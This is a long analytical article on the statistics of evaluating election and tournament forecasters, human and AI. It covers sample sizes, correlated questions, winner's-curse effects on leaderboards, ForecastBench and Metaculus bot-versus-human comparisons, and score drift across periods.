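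The researchers first compared a forecaster who has a fixed chance of naming the winner of each election with a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin. They assumed that elections are independent and that the pundit learns nothing from the forecaster. They then worked out how many elections it would take for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections | Years |
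|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had named the winner in three of the previous four elections. If its true accuracy were 75%, it would need 96 years to pass this test.

Next, they compared probabilities instead of calls. In every simulated election, one candidate had an 89% chance of winning, the probability that FiveThirtyEight's final 2020 forecast gave Joe Biden. An ideal forecaster who always said 89% needed 28 years for a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always said 50%. Against someone who always said 85%, the ideal forecaster needed 2,588 years.

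The second result is so large because the expected difference in Brier score is only 0.04², or 0.0016, which few people who use forecasts would care about. However, the researchers' standard is more lenient than an ordinary significance test, because it requires the better forecaster to be ahead, but not by enough to rule out luck. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the same comparison would take about 1,500 elections, or 6,000 years.

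Grimmer and colleagues show that using each presidential election's results from the 50 states and the District of Columbia does not solve the problem, because elections are the clusters and states are questions within them. Adding states or counties cannot average away a polling error that affects many of them at once.

To measure how much the state results help, they treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections. Each election had a complete electoral map, drawn with the model's correlations between states. In each sequence, they compared FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast, which was correct by construction, with four others: forecasts from The Cycle and *The Economist*, prices from the betting exchange PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. The table gives the number of elections needed to distinguish each of the four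 from the correct forecast.

| Competing forecast | Electoral votes (squared error) | State winners called | State-level Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 529 | 55 | 17 |
| The Economist | 302 | 317 | 21 |
| PredictIt | 33 | 23 | 22 |
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 29 | 27 | 14 |

State-level probabilities add information. For The Cycle, they reduce the wait from 529 elections to 17. But 17 elections still take 68 years, and the simulation assumes that politics and polling never change. A better state-level score also doesn't guarantee a better national forecast, because a few large, close states usually decide who wins.

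Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that forecasts should not be judged only by whether they named the winner. Good models in 1984 predicted that Ronald Reagan would win about 60% of the two-party vote, not merely that he would win, and scoring the predicted margin uses that extra information. Gelman also quoted Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight, who pointed out that someone flipping a coin doesn't know that Wyoming reliably votes Republican and Connecticut reliably votes Democratic. *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* (Berry, 2024) also argues that several statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time, and that forecasts that have survived many election cycles are probably informative.

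These replies are convincing about coin-flippers but much less so about rival experts. Morris accepted that a coin-flipper is a weak opponent and proposed a "smarter pundit" who predicts that each state will vote as it did last time. Serious forecasters all give nearly the same probability for Wyoming, so the paired score difference there is close to zero whoever wins. The evidence for telling them apart comes mostly from the competitive states, where their forecasts differ and where the same polling error can affect all the states. Gelman agreed that accuracy alone cannot settle which of several reasonable forecasts is best.

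Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth. The polls did better in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals did better in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error in the two-party vote was 0.9 percentage points for polls and 1.0 for fundamentals. Scoring vote margins reduces the noise within each election, but the sample is still only four elections.

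### A guarantee when questions are correlated

The sample-size formula needs an estimate of ρ. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) instead proves how many questions are enough for a competition to choose a good forecaster whenever correlation stays within certain limits. The paper's "events" are individual yes-or-no outcomes, so each one corresponds to a forecasting question.

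The competition measures accuracy by the average squared distance between a forecaster's probabilities and the true ones. A winner counts as good if their accuracy is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best competitor's. The competition picks its winner at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with total score. This rule, called Multiplicative Weights, weakens the incentive to exaggerate forecasts to win.

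The condition on correlation allows each question a block of at most b questions, including itself, that can be correlated in any way. Learning the outcomes of all the questions outside the block must change the question's probability by less than a small amount, c. Blocks can overlap, so the condition also covers a sequence in which each outcome depends strongly on the one before.

The theorem guarantees a good winner, except with a chosen failure probability, if c is at most ε/20 and the number of questions is at least:

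400 × b² × ln(8 × number of forecasters / failure probability) / ε²

When the questions are independent, b is 1 and the required number grows with 1/ε², as in the ordinary sample-size formula. With blocks of five, the required number is 25 times as large. Adding forecasters has little effect because their number appears only inside the logarithm. At a 5% failure probability, going from 10 to 100 forecasters raises the required number by 31%.

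The factor b² is larger than the design effect. In separate clusters of b perfectly correlated questions, the design effect is b, so five times as many questions would be enough for clusters of five. The theorem's factor is 25 because the result must hold for every arrangement that meets its conditions, including overlapping blocks. In the proof, the total score is built up in steps that can each be as large as b instead of 1. The bound on random variation in the total therefore grows in proportion to b, and offsetting that takes b² times as many questions. Frongillo and colleagues prove that this many questions are enough but do not know how many are necessary.

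The formula is useful for showing which kinds of correlation organisers can overcome by adding questions, but they should not use it to decide how many questions to ask. With ten forecasters, a 5% failure probability and a very generous tolerance of 0.1, it requires about 295,000 independent questions, or 7.4 million with blocks of five.

The guarantee also requires each forecaster to believe that the correlations stay within the same limits, b and c, and not to revise their beliefs in response to other people's forecasts. Forecasters submit all their forecasts before any question resolves. They can be strategic, but they must avoid reports that would lower their chance of winning no matter what the others did. Under these conditions, their reports stay within ε/10 of their true beliefs.

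The bound on the random error in an average score is c plus a term that shrinks as questions are added. Adding questions does not reduce c. With a tolerance of 0.1, c can be at most 0.005, so learning every outcome outside a question's block must move that question's probability by less than half a percentage point. A shock that affects everything makes this limit hard to meet.

Their election example shows how demanding this is. They suggest grouping local races by state and counting national influences in c. But the results from 49 states would reveal much about a national swing, and that information could move the probability in a close race in the remaining state by far more than half a point. Putting every race into one block removes the problem with c, but b then equals the total number of questions, so the required number is always larger than the number available.

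In a simpler example, a single coin flip decides whether every question has a 25% or a 75% chance of resolving yes. Before the flip, each question's true probability is 50%, so a forecaster who gives 50% on every question is perfectly accurate by the researchers' definition. But if one rival gives 25% on every question and another gives 75%, then with many questions one of them will almost certainly beat that forecaster. Nobody could tell from the scores whether the winning rival was lucky or knew how the coin would land.

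## Reading a leaderboard when one event can decide the ranking

When one event decides many of the questions on a leaderboard, the top-ranked forecaster tends to be one who guessed that event correctly, even if others gave better probabilities. Paleka and colleagues quantify this effect in a game much like Frongillo's coin-flip example.

### A bet on a hidden coin

Someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. Every later flip uses a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden flip landed heads, or a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Three forecasters give a probability of heads for each later flip. The first always says 2/3, betting that the hidden coin landed heads, and the second always says 1/3. The third always says 1/2, which is calibrated because half of the later flips come up heads over many repetitions of the whole game.

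The table gives each forecaster's expected log score per flip, where closer to zero is better.

| Forecast | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A strictly proper score guarantees that the calibrated forecaster does best over many games, but a leaderboard records only one. Whichever way the hidden coin landed in that game, one of the two bettors has a better expected score than the calibrated forecaster, and with enough flips that bettor will almost certainly win.

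Over 100 flips, saying 2/3 gains 0.288 on each head and loses 0.405 on each tail compared with the calibrated forecaster's 1/2, so it scores better with 59 or more heads. By symmetry, saying 1/3 scores better with 41 or fewer. The calibrated forecaster therefore wins only with 42 to 58 heads. If the coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, the number of heads averages about 67, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and falls in that range only about 4% of the time. The probability is the same for a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads, so each bettor wins about 48% of the games.

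The Brier score gives the same cut-offs, so switching scores doesn't help. Adding flips lowers the calibrated forecaster's chance of winning, to only about 0.2% with 300 flips.

In a real contest, the hidden coin could be an election. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of passing if one candidate wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and the race is even. The calibrated forecast is 50%, but an entrant who wants to finish first may do better by assuming one candidate will win and answering 80% or 20% on every such question. Paleka's group quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each forecast. They also cite work by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen showing that contests can reward this behaviour even when the outcomes are uncorrelated.

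Nobody knows how much language models bet this way. Paleka and colleagues considered this unclear in 2025 because models often gave inconsistent answers to related questions, and a bet works only if the forecaster's answers to those questions assume the same outcome. Newer systems may be more consistent. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes tools that cross-check assumptions across connected events, such as oil prices and the war in the Middle East. But a consistent forecaster can still average over both outcomes of an event, so consistency alone is not evidence of betting.

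An evaluator could test directly for betting by asking the model for the probability of each election result, then the probability of each policy under each result, and finally an ordinary forecast for each policy. If the ordinary forecasts are usually close to the policy probabilities under one result, and not to the average weighted by the probability of each result, the model is betting on that result.

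### Why the top entry looks better than it is

A leaderboard can reward bets even if nobody makes them deliberately. Models lean different ways on an election, and those that lean towards the eventual winner rise in the ranking. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, meaning the top score usually overstates the skill of whoever achieved it. In the coin game, the winning bettor's average Brier score is typically about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the calibrated forecaster. In the next game, with a new hidden coin, the same bettor's expected score is 0.28.

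The more entries a leaderboard has, the more the leader's score tends to owe to luck. If luck is normally distributed and independent between entries, the best of 10 equally skilled entries will score about 1.5 standard errors better than its true level on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. When entries differ in skill, part of the leader's advantage is real. Suppose the true Brier scores of 100 entries have a standard deviation of 0.01, and luck adds variation of the same size. The leader will then score about 0.035 better than the average entry, but only half of that lead will reflect skill.

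Covering more events makes any one bettor less likely to outscore a calibrated forecaster, but a large group of bettors can still be likely to include one who does. Suppose there are ten hidden coins, each flipped so many times that scores depend only on the bets. A wrong bet loses about three times as much as a right one gains, so a bettor must be right about at least eight coins to beat the calibrated forecaster. The chance of that is about 5%. Among 100 bettors who choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.6%.

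Forecasts from real entries aren't independent, because many entries use the same language models and news sources. Several may reach the top together because they all made the same correct guess. Similar systems at the top should therefore not count as separate confirmations that the method works.

Metaculus ranks its bots on the sum of their scores instead of the average, which makes it harder to win with a short lucky run. In its spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. The rule doesn't penalise a bot that answers every question and bets on one event.

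### The evidence for parity on ForecastBench

In its July 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute reported tests of several leading systems, each starting from the assumption that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time.

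These results give little reason to think that either side is better, but they do not show that the two are equal. A small enough evaluation would also fail to distinguish a superforecaster from someone flipping a coin. To support a claim of equality, an analyst has to choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then show that the plausible range for the true gap, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within that margin.

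The plausible range is wide on the market questions. For each of these questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the entry's score, giving a paired difference that is negative when the entry beats the market. In an August 2026 reanalysis, Dominus calculated differences of −0.0220 for Cassi and −0.0173 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Their 95% intervals imply standard errors of about 0.009 each.

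Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors combine as in an unpaired comparison. Cassi's lead is 0.0047, with a 95% interval from a lead of 0.029 to a deficit of 0.020. A deficit of that size would be larger than the superforecasters' estimated lead over the market. The interval would be wider if questions about the same events were correlated.

More AI forecasts can't remove the uncertainty in the human score, which depends on 39 superforecasters and the 57 resolved market questions from the single 2024 round. Even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the human standard error would limit the comparison to 80% power only for gaps of about 0.024 or more. The four p-values are also not independent, because all four AI entries are compared with the same human baseline. If the superforecasters were unlucky with the events of late 2024, every AI entry would look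 better by the same amount.

The institute included several of these warnings with its own claim. It said that comparing today's AI systems with forecasts from 2024 depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Other people can leave out these qualifications when they repeat the result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites ForecastBench as one of its examples for the claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance.

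Metaculus was more careful with a similar result. In spring 2026, its team of bots scored −1.25 against its professional forecasters on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus warned readers not to confuse this with a tie. The interval excludes a deficit close to the −20.0 of the second quarter of 2025, so the evidence that the bots did much better on this set is stronger than the evidence that they have caught up.

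The professionals scored better on 64% of those 99 questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. A few questions may therefore account for much of the apparent parity. If several of them depended on the same event, removing those questions could change the result considerably.

### Good Judgment's objection

Later in July, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the claim compares improving AI systems with a human result from 2024. The superforecasters behind that result worked largely alone and updated little, whereas the company's forecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites earlier research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

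The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but this objection is sound. The test compares AI systems with the median of individual forecasts under the conditions of that round. ForecastBench has not tested whether a superforecaster team would beat the same AI systems today.

Good Judgment also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to answer from a database. It adds that AI systems may copy market prices. In earlier results from the institute, forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

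Copying the market price also reduces how much evidence a market score contains, because only questions where an entry's forecast differs from the price help to show whether it can beat the market. Dominus found that one anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. That entry therefore has far fewer informative questions than its question count suggests, and clustering could reduce the number further.

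Close agreement with market prices doesn't show that an entry copied them, as Dominus acknowledges, because independent research could lead to the same probabilities. The superforecasters could also see the price on each of the 90 market questions in their round, and some referred to it in their explanations.

Good Judgment's evidence that humans forecast better than AI also depends on few events. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. It says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight of these decisions a year, and consecutive decisions depend on much the same inflation and employment figures.

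Good Judgment's main example is a rate cut in September 2025, to which superforecasters gave a 100% chance when the market probability was in the low 90s. If the market had been at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been better by only 0.0064. A single cut also can't show whether their certainty was justified. Good Judgment says it hasn't seen language models match superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

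### Testing 527 entries against the market

Dominus mainly tested whether any entry could beat the market price. The reanalysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each entry, Dominus resampled individual questions 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for the average difference from the market.

| Entry | Difference from the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
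| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Only these two entries had intervals entirely on the better side of zero, and luck could easily account for both. Dominus counted 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 were exactly as accurate as the market, about two would still have such intervals by chance.

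Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 5% × k/527. The smallest would have to be below about 0.0001 to pass alone, so neither entry remained significantly better than the market. However, 442 entries were significantly worse.

The result for the two leaders depends on testing for winners and losers separately. A single procedure covering both directions would probably have counted both leaders as discoveries, because 5% of about 440 discoveries allows about 22 false ones. Those 22 could include the only two winners, so separate testing protects better against a false claim that an entry beats the market.

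Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve attention even without the correction, because other people had named both before the reanalysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench had chosen as its human benchmark before their questions resolved, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because of its position on the leaderboard, which used many of the same scores that Dominus tested. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 therefore needs some allowance for selection.

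Clustering could weaken both results further. The superforecasters' interval would reach zero if it were about 10% wider, which corresponds to a design effect of only 1.2. The design effect would be that large if the questions came in pairs with a correlation of 0.2 between the score differences in each pair, or if the average correlation across all pairs of the 57 questions were 0.004.

Cassi's interval would have to be a third wider, which requires a design effect of about 1.8. Groups of five questions with the same correlation of 0.2 would produce that. Correlation could also narrow the intervals if an entry's forecasts leaned in opposite directions on related questions. The forecasts and scoring code are public, so an analyst could measure the effect by grouping the questions by event and running a cluster bootstrap.

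The superforecasters' lead is small enough for one event to have produced it. Their average lead of 0.0173 over 57 questions adds up to 0.99. Suppose the market gave 80% to the wrong outcome on three questions about one event, while the superforecasters gave it 50%. Their advantage would be 0.39 on each question, or 1.17 in total, so they would be behind the market on the other 54 questions.

### An AI system wins the Metaculus Cup

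On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The bot, which Jeffrey Liang built in less than 150 hours, finished ahead of hundreds of entrants and four funded start-ups. Other bots came second and fifth. Metaculus holds three of these four-month tournaments a year.

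Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that each season has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. Partway through the summer, only two of the ten leading humans from the spring were in the top ten again. Preseen, a forecasting company, had come third in the spring, but its Preseen-Chestnut bot had fallen to 40th. These changes could reflect new methods or new rivals, but we would also expect them if luck decided many of the places.

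The win is evidence that bots can compete for first place, but it comes from only one season. Three bots finishing in the top five is stronger evidence than a single winner, but weaker than three independent successes. The bots answered questions about the same events, including the price of Brent crude oil and a hantavirus outbreak, and some may have used the same language models, so a few shared guesses could have raised all three in the ranking.

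A ranking also depends on who competed. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head contests. In Metaculus's spring comparison of bots and its professional forecasters on 99 shared questions, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

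Repeated wins would be more informative. If bots and humans were equally likely to win each Cup, bots would have to win five in a row for the probability of the streak to fall below 5%. At three Cups a year, that would take about 20 months. Full results would show a difference sooner, because knowing only who won leaves out most of the information in the scores.

### Dropping one event at a time

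The example below shows how to check whether a ranking depends on one event. Three forecasters, X, Y and Z, answered the same number of questions on each of six events. For each event, the table shows their average Brier scores and their ranking, from best to worst, with that event removed.

| Event | X | Y | Z | Order without this event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Y, Z, X |
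| Trade deal | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | X, Y, Z |
| Ceasefire | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | X, Z, Y |
| Rate cut | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | X, Y, Z |
| Outbreak | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | X, Y, Z |
| Merger | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | X, Y, Z |
| Average | 0.160 | 0.165 | 0.170 | |

1. **Find the events behind the gap.** For each event, add up the paired score differences and divide by the total number of questions in the set. X leads Y by 0.005 overall. The election contributes 0.033 in X's favour, and the other five events contribute 0.028 in Y's favour.
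2. **Drop each event in turn.** Remove all the questions that the event decided, including any in other clusters, and recompute the ranks. Without the election, X falls from first to last. Publish the result for every event, because an analyst who reports only some of them can make a ranking look as solid or as fragile as they like.
3. **Report rank intervals.** Resample whole events with a cluster bootstrap, rank the forecasters in each new dataset, and give the middle 95% of each forecaster's ranks. The intervals here are 1 to 3 for X, 1 to 3 for Y and 2 to 3 for Z. X comes last in every dataset that omits the election, which is a third of them. With only six events, even these intervals may be too narrow.

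The original average should stay in the results alongside these checks, because X may have had excellent reasons for the election forecast, and permanently deleting it would penalise X for being right about the most important event in the set. If the order stays the same whichever event the analyst drops, no single event decides the ranking, though a shock that affected all the events still could.

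## Checking whether a result from one period holds in the next

Dropping one event at a time won't reveal a shock that affects a whole season, so an evaluator also needs results from other seasons. To see how much a regime shift, a change in conditions between periods, can matter, suppose two forecasters, C and D, answer questions about whether something will change, such as whether a ceasefire will collapse or a minister will resign. C expects little to change and gives every question a 10% chance of yes, while D gives each 25%.

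| Quarter | Share resolving yes | C's Brier score | D's Brier score | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.1125 | −0.0225 |
| Crisis | 40% | 0.3300 | 0.2625 | 0.0675 |

C scores better whenever fewer than 17.5% of the questions resolve yes. If one quarter in four is a crisis, C's three wins of 0.0225 offset its one loss of 0.0675, and the two forecasters score equally well in the long run. An evaluator who collects questions only in a calm quarter will conclude that C is better.

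AI systems can have habits like C's. The prompt for Metaculus's in-house bots includes the statement that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". In spring 2026, 67% of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved no, close to the site's usual rate of about 70%. A no usually means that nothing changed, so the advice probably helped that season, but it could hurt in a season when more changed.

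### Adding periods to the variance formula

The earlier formula for clustered questions split the variance of an average into one part for events and one for questions. Periods add a third part:

variance of the measured gap = σ_P²/T + σ_E²/k + σ_Q²/n

Here T is the number of periods, k the total number of events and n the total number of questions. The standard deviation σ_P describes how much the true gap varies from one period to the next, σ_E how much events differ within a period, and σ_Q how much questions differ within an event. The formula assumes that the periods are independent and equal in size.

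With one period, the first term stays at σ_P² no matter how many events and questions the evaluator adds. Suppose one forecaster leads another by 0.01, σ_P is also 0.01, and each event has five questions. Suppose also that, within a period, the paired score differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and ρ = 0.3.

| Total questions | Standard error reported from one period | Actual, 1 period | Actual, 4 periods | Actual, 10 periods |
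|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0070 | 0.0122 | 0.0086 | 0.0077 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0102 | 0.0055 | 0.0039 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

An analyst with 10,000 questions from one period would report a gap 4.5 standard errors from zero. That is correct for comparing performance in that period, but the same gap is only about one standard error from zero when used to judge who is better in general. For that purpose, 1,000 questions spread over four periods would give a more precise answer than 100,000 from a single period.

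Even a σ_P of 0.01 limits a single period to the equivalent of about 225 independent questions, although it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.004 between any two score differences from that period.

As with any common shock, the data from a single period contain no information about σ_P. Even four periods give only a rough estimate. If the gaps are normally distributed, 95% of estimates of their standard deviation will fall between 0.27 and 1.77 times the true value. When the gap equals σ_P, as in this example, a t-test on the period averages needs about ten periods (two and a half years if each is a quarter) for 80% power, even with unlimited questions in each.

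Comparing more models in the same season doesn't test whether a result holds in another season. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran standard and longer-reasoning versions of eight language models. The longer-reasoning version won all eight comparisons, which would happen by luck once in 256 times if the comparisons were independent. Metaculus warned that they are not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. If the events of that spring happened to suit longer reasoning, they could have favoured it in all eight pairs.

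### Five seasons of bots against professionals

Metaculus has compared a bot team with its professional forecasters in five seasons. A negative score means the bots did worse. The intervals come from Metaculus, and dividing their half-widths by about 2 gives the standard errors.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 5.3 |
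| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 5.4 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.8 |

The bots' score fell by 11.1 points between late 2024 and mid-2025, but this is weak evidence that they got worse. If all the questions were independent, the standard error of the change would be the square root of 5.0² + 4.3², or 6.6, and the fall would be about 1.7 standard errors. With a design effect of 2 in both seasons, it would be 1.2 standard errors. These were also the best and worst of four seasons, and chance tends to produce a larger gap between the best and worst than between two seasons chosen in advance.

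A test of all four early seasons together gives no evidence that the gap changed. If the true gap had been the same throughout, the scores would differ at least this much about 31% of the time. The best single estimate of the gap is −14.9, which is consistent with Metaculus's remark that the bots' true score might have been −15 in all four quarters.

These seasons also show how hard it is to estimate σ_P. The four scores have a standard deviation of 5.2, and the sampling error within each season would produce about 5.0 on its own. Subtracting the variances gives an estimate of about 1.5 points for σ_P, but with only four seasons the 95% interval runs from zero to about 19.

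Several other things changed between seasons:

- Bot makers could switch to newer models or rewrite their prompts at any time. The bot side was a single bot in late 2024 and a team of ten in spring 2026.
- Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions in early 2025 and began asking for numerical forecasts directly. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions, −23.2 on numerical ones and −32.9 on multiple choice. The late-2024 questions were all yes-or-no, so a like-for-like comparison shows a fall of 5.9 points, about half of the total.
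- Metaculus switched from hand-picked to random questions for the professionals during 2025.
- A season lasted three months at first and about four by 2026.

With so many changes and only five seasons, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

The improvement in spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck on individual questions. The score rose by 18.8 points, about 4 standard errors, and the design effect would have to exceed 4 in both seasons to bring the rise below 1.96 standard errors. But a period standard deviation of about 6 points would also bring it below that threshold, and the first four seasons can't rule that out.

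Other evidence suggests that the bots did improve. The standard deviation of the scores across questions fell from about 42 points in mid-2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. Each score depends on the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so the bots' probabilities were probably much closer to the professionals' than before. Easier questions could also have reduced the variation.

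An unchanged bot can help distinguish progress from a change in the world. Metaculus has used nearly the same prompt for its in-house bots since 2024. The one built on OpenAI's o3 model finished second out of 96 in mid-2025. In spring 2026, an o3 bot ranked outside the top 20 out of 173, which suggests that the competition had become stronger. o3's training data was also older by then, which may explain part of the decline.

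The top-scoring search provider also changed from season to season. In Metaculus's earlier tests, bots using the news service AskNews scored higher than those using Exa or Perplexity, though not significantly. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same language model with different search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with a score of 3.47 (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), just ahead of AskNews with 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76).

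A change of leader does not by itself indicate a regime shift. If all eleven arrangements were equally good, last season's leader would have a one-in-eleven chance of leading again. A developer who chose a provider from a single season's ranking would probably have based that choice on luck.

### How quickly old scores become less useful

If period effects were independent, a score from three years ago would predict a model's next score as well as one from last month. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested this on 19 open models and variants with 12 benchmarks of dated material. The tasks included answering biomedical questions, classifying patents and matching legal citations, but no benchmark consisted of forecasting questions. For each model and benchmark, they grouped the scores by the date of the material and used earlier scores to predict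 later ones.

The prediction errors grew steadily with the age of the score. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for several ways of predicting the next score.

| Method | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Exponential smoothing averages past scores, giving older ones less weight. Chronos-2 is an AI model trained to extrapolate series of numbers. Both predicted the next month's score better than the latest score alone did, probably because a single month's score is noisier than a year's.

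Old scores were even less useful on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. After Thomas and colleagues grouped related models together, a month-old score differed from the current one by an average of 8 percentage points, and a year-old score by 19. Even when the researchers used only problems released after each model's training cutoff, predicting from the latest month gave 39% less error than predicting from the average of all earlier months. This suggests that older scores were not less useful only because models had seen the older problems in training.

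On newer material, two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about news articles. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the material's age by subtracting a fixed amount for each year.

Errors in predicting a score matter less when the aim is to compare two forecasters. If one year's material is harder for every model, all the scores can fall without changing the ranking. Thomas and colleagues therefore subtracted the average error across all 19 models, leaving only the errors that could change a ranking. The advantage of the latest score over the all-time average as a predictor of the next score then fell from 35% to 26% for yearly scores, and from 20% to 3% for monthly ones. Choosing a model by last month's score picked the best one less often than choosing by the all-time average.

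A long average can also preserve an outdated ranking. On a benchmark where models identify a paper's subject from its title, Llama-3.1-70B was the top model by all-time average for all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but Qwen3-32B, with reasoning mode on, performed best in 10 of them.

These findings favour giving recent seasons of a forecasting tournament more weight while still using the older ones. Most of the 12 benchmarks had thousands of examples a year, so their yearly scores were fairly precise. A tournament season with about a hundred questions has far more sampling error, and using only the latest season would discard most of the evidence.

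### Stability and drift on ForecastBench

ForecastBench runs a new round every two weeks and waits 50 days before adding a new model to its leaderboard. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear there on 20 October. Bastani and colleagues say they found in their analysis that a reliable estimate requires about 50 days of predictions.

Dominus also reports the institute's findings that the correlation between rankings on market questions levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there after 50 days. These figures are consistent, because if performance is roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.8 implies that about 70% of the top quarter will stay there.

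A correlation of this size is enough to separate strong models from weak ones. It is less useful for deciding which of the leaders is best, since three in ten models in the top quarter drop out of it. If sampling error were the only cause of changes in rank, the correlation should keep approaching 1 as more questions resolve. Its levelling off below 1 could reflect period effects, but error in the ranking used for comparison could also cause it.

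The 50-day wait does little to protect against a regime shift. It covers at most four rounds, and only the 7-day and 30-day versions of the dataset questions can resolve in that time. If a model entered during a calm autumn, its first rank would be based entirely on results from that autumn.

The published scores can also drift when nobody's forecasts have changed. On market questions, the superforecasters' rating fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had submitted all their forecasts in July 2024. The rating is the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. Dominus traced the fall to the way the leaderboard calculates it:

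index = 100 × [1 − √(market's average Brier score + forecaster's average difference from the market)]

The market's average covers all resolved market questions, including thousands that the superforecasters never answered.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
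| Index for the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The market's average rose by 37% because the pool of questions became harder. The events may have been less predictable, or the mix of questions may have changed. One more of the superforecasters' own questions resolved in July, but Dominus expects that this changed the result only slightly.

Comparing index values from different dates can therefore be misleading. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly reported 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system on market questions. By August, the best AI system had 76.6. A system that scored 75.8 in April and kept the same difference from the market would have scored 71.8 in August, so the improvement was almost five points on the August scale, although the best AI system's index value rose by less than one point.

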